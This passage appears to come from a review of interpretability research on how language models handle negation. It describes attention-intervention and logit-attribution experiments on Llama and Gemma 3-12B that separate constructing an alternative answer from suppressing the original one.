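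Llama gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one on 95.2% of the prompts without negation, but on only 50.5% of the negated ones. Adding the negation still moved the logit difference in the right direction 97.4% of the time, so the model was responding to "not", but often too weakly to give the right answer the higher logit.

To find out where, Zhou and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to anything except itself and the first token. Doing this in a few layers around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so attention there supports the right answer. Doing it around layer 17 increased accuracy, so attention there favours the wrong answer. Blocking attention in every layer from a chosen starting layer onward raised accuracy to 67.8%, though this figure may be slightly too high because they chose the starting layer that worked best.

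These interventions give the sign of attention's effect on the right answer's lead over the wrong one, but they can't distinguish construction from suppression, because both increase that lead. To tell them apart, Zhou and colleagues converted the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 into logits and looked at the ten words each output raised or lowered most. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer raised a word related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas". In more than 30%, at least one layer lowered a word related to the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe".

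They conclude that construction plays the larger role. This is plausible, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. "Not in Europe" covers many more words than "in Europe", so a related word is more likely to appear among the top ten by chance. Counting how often the same words appear on prompts without a negation would give a baseline. The choice between promotion and suppression therefore depends on direct attribution, although the evidence that layer 14 matters comes from interventions.

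Yoon, Lim and colleagues provide interventional evidence for both in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026). They first tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. It did so more often when it had been more confident in the original answer.

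In Gemma 3-12B, they found attention heads that support the original answer, such as "Madrid", but do so less when the question contains "not". Yoon and colleagues call this suppression, but it differs from what the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small do:

| | Contribution to "Madrid", ordinary question | Same, negated question | Change in "Madrid" if one removes the head from the negated run |
|---|---|---|---|
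| Supporting head that weakens | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Suppressive head that switches on | 0 | −2 | +2 |

In this illustration, negation lowers the logit by 2 in both cases, but only the second head is suppressive. When Yoon and colleagues restored the heads' outputs to their values on the ordinary question, the model's preference for the original answer increased, which confirms that the weakening matters. They also found hidden units that promote an alternative such as "Paris". Restoring those units to their values on the ordinary question weakened the alternative.

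The same changes occurred when the model wrongly repeated its answer, but they were smaller. In successful cases, negation cut one head's attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", from 36.3% to 8.6%. In failures, the drop was smaller, from 38.1% to 17.2%.

Yoon and colleagues then strengthened each change in cases where the model had repeated the original answer. Removing what the selected heads retrieved from those words reduced the share of repeated answers from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the negation's effect on the selected hidden units reduced it to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. So in these failures, promoting an alternative helped much more than further weakening support for the original answer. But the hidden units tend to promote the same few alternatives whatever the original answer was, so if "Paris" is one of them and the question is about France,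 they promote the answer the model should avoid.
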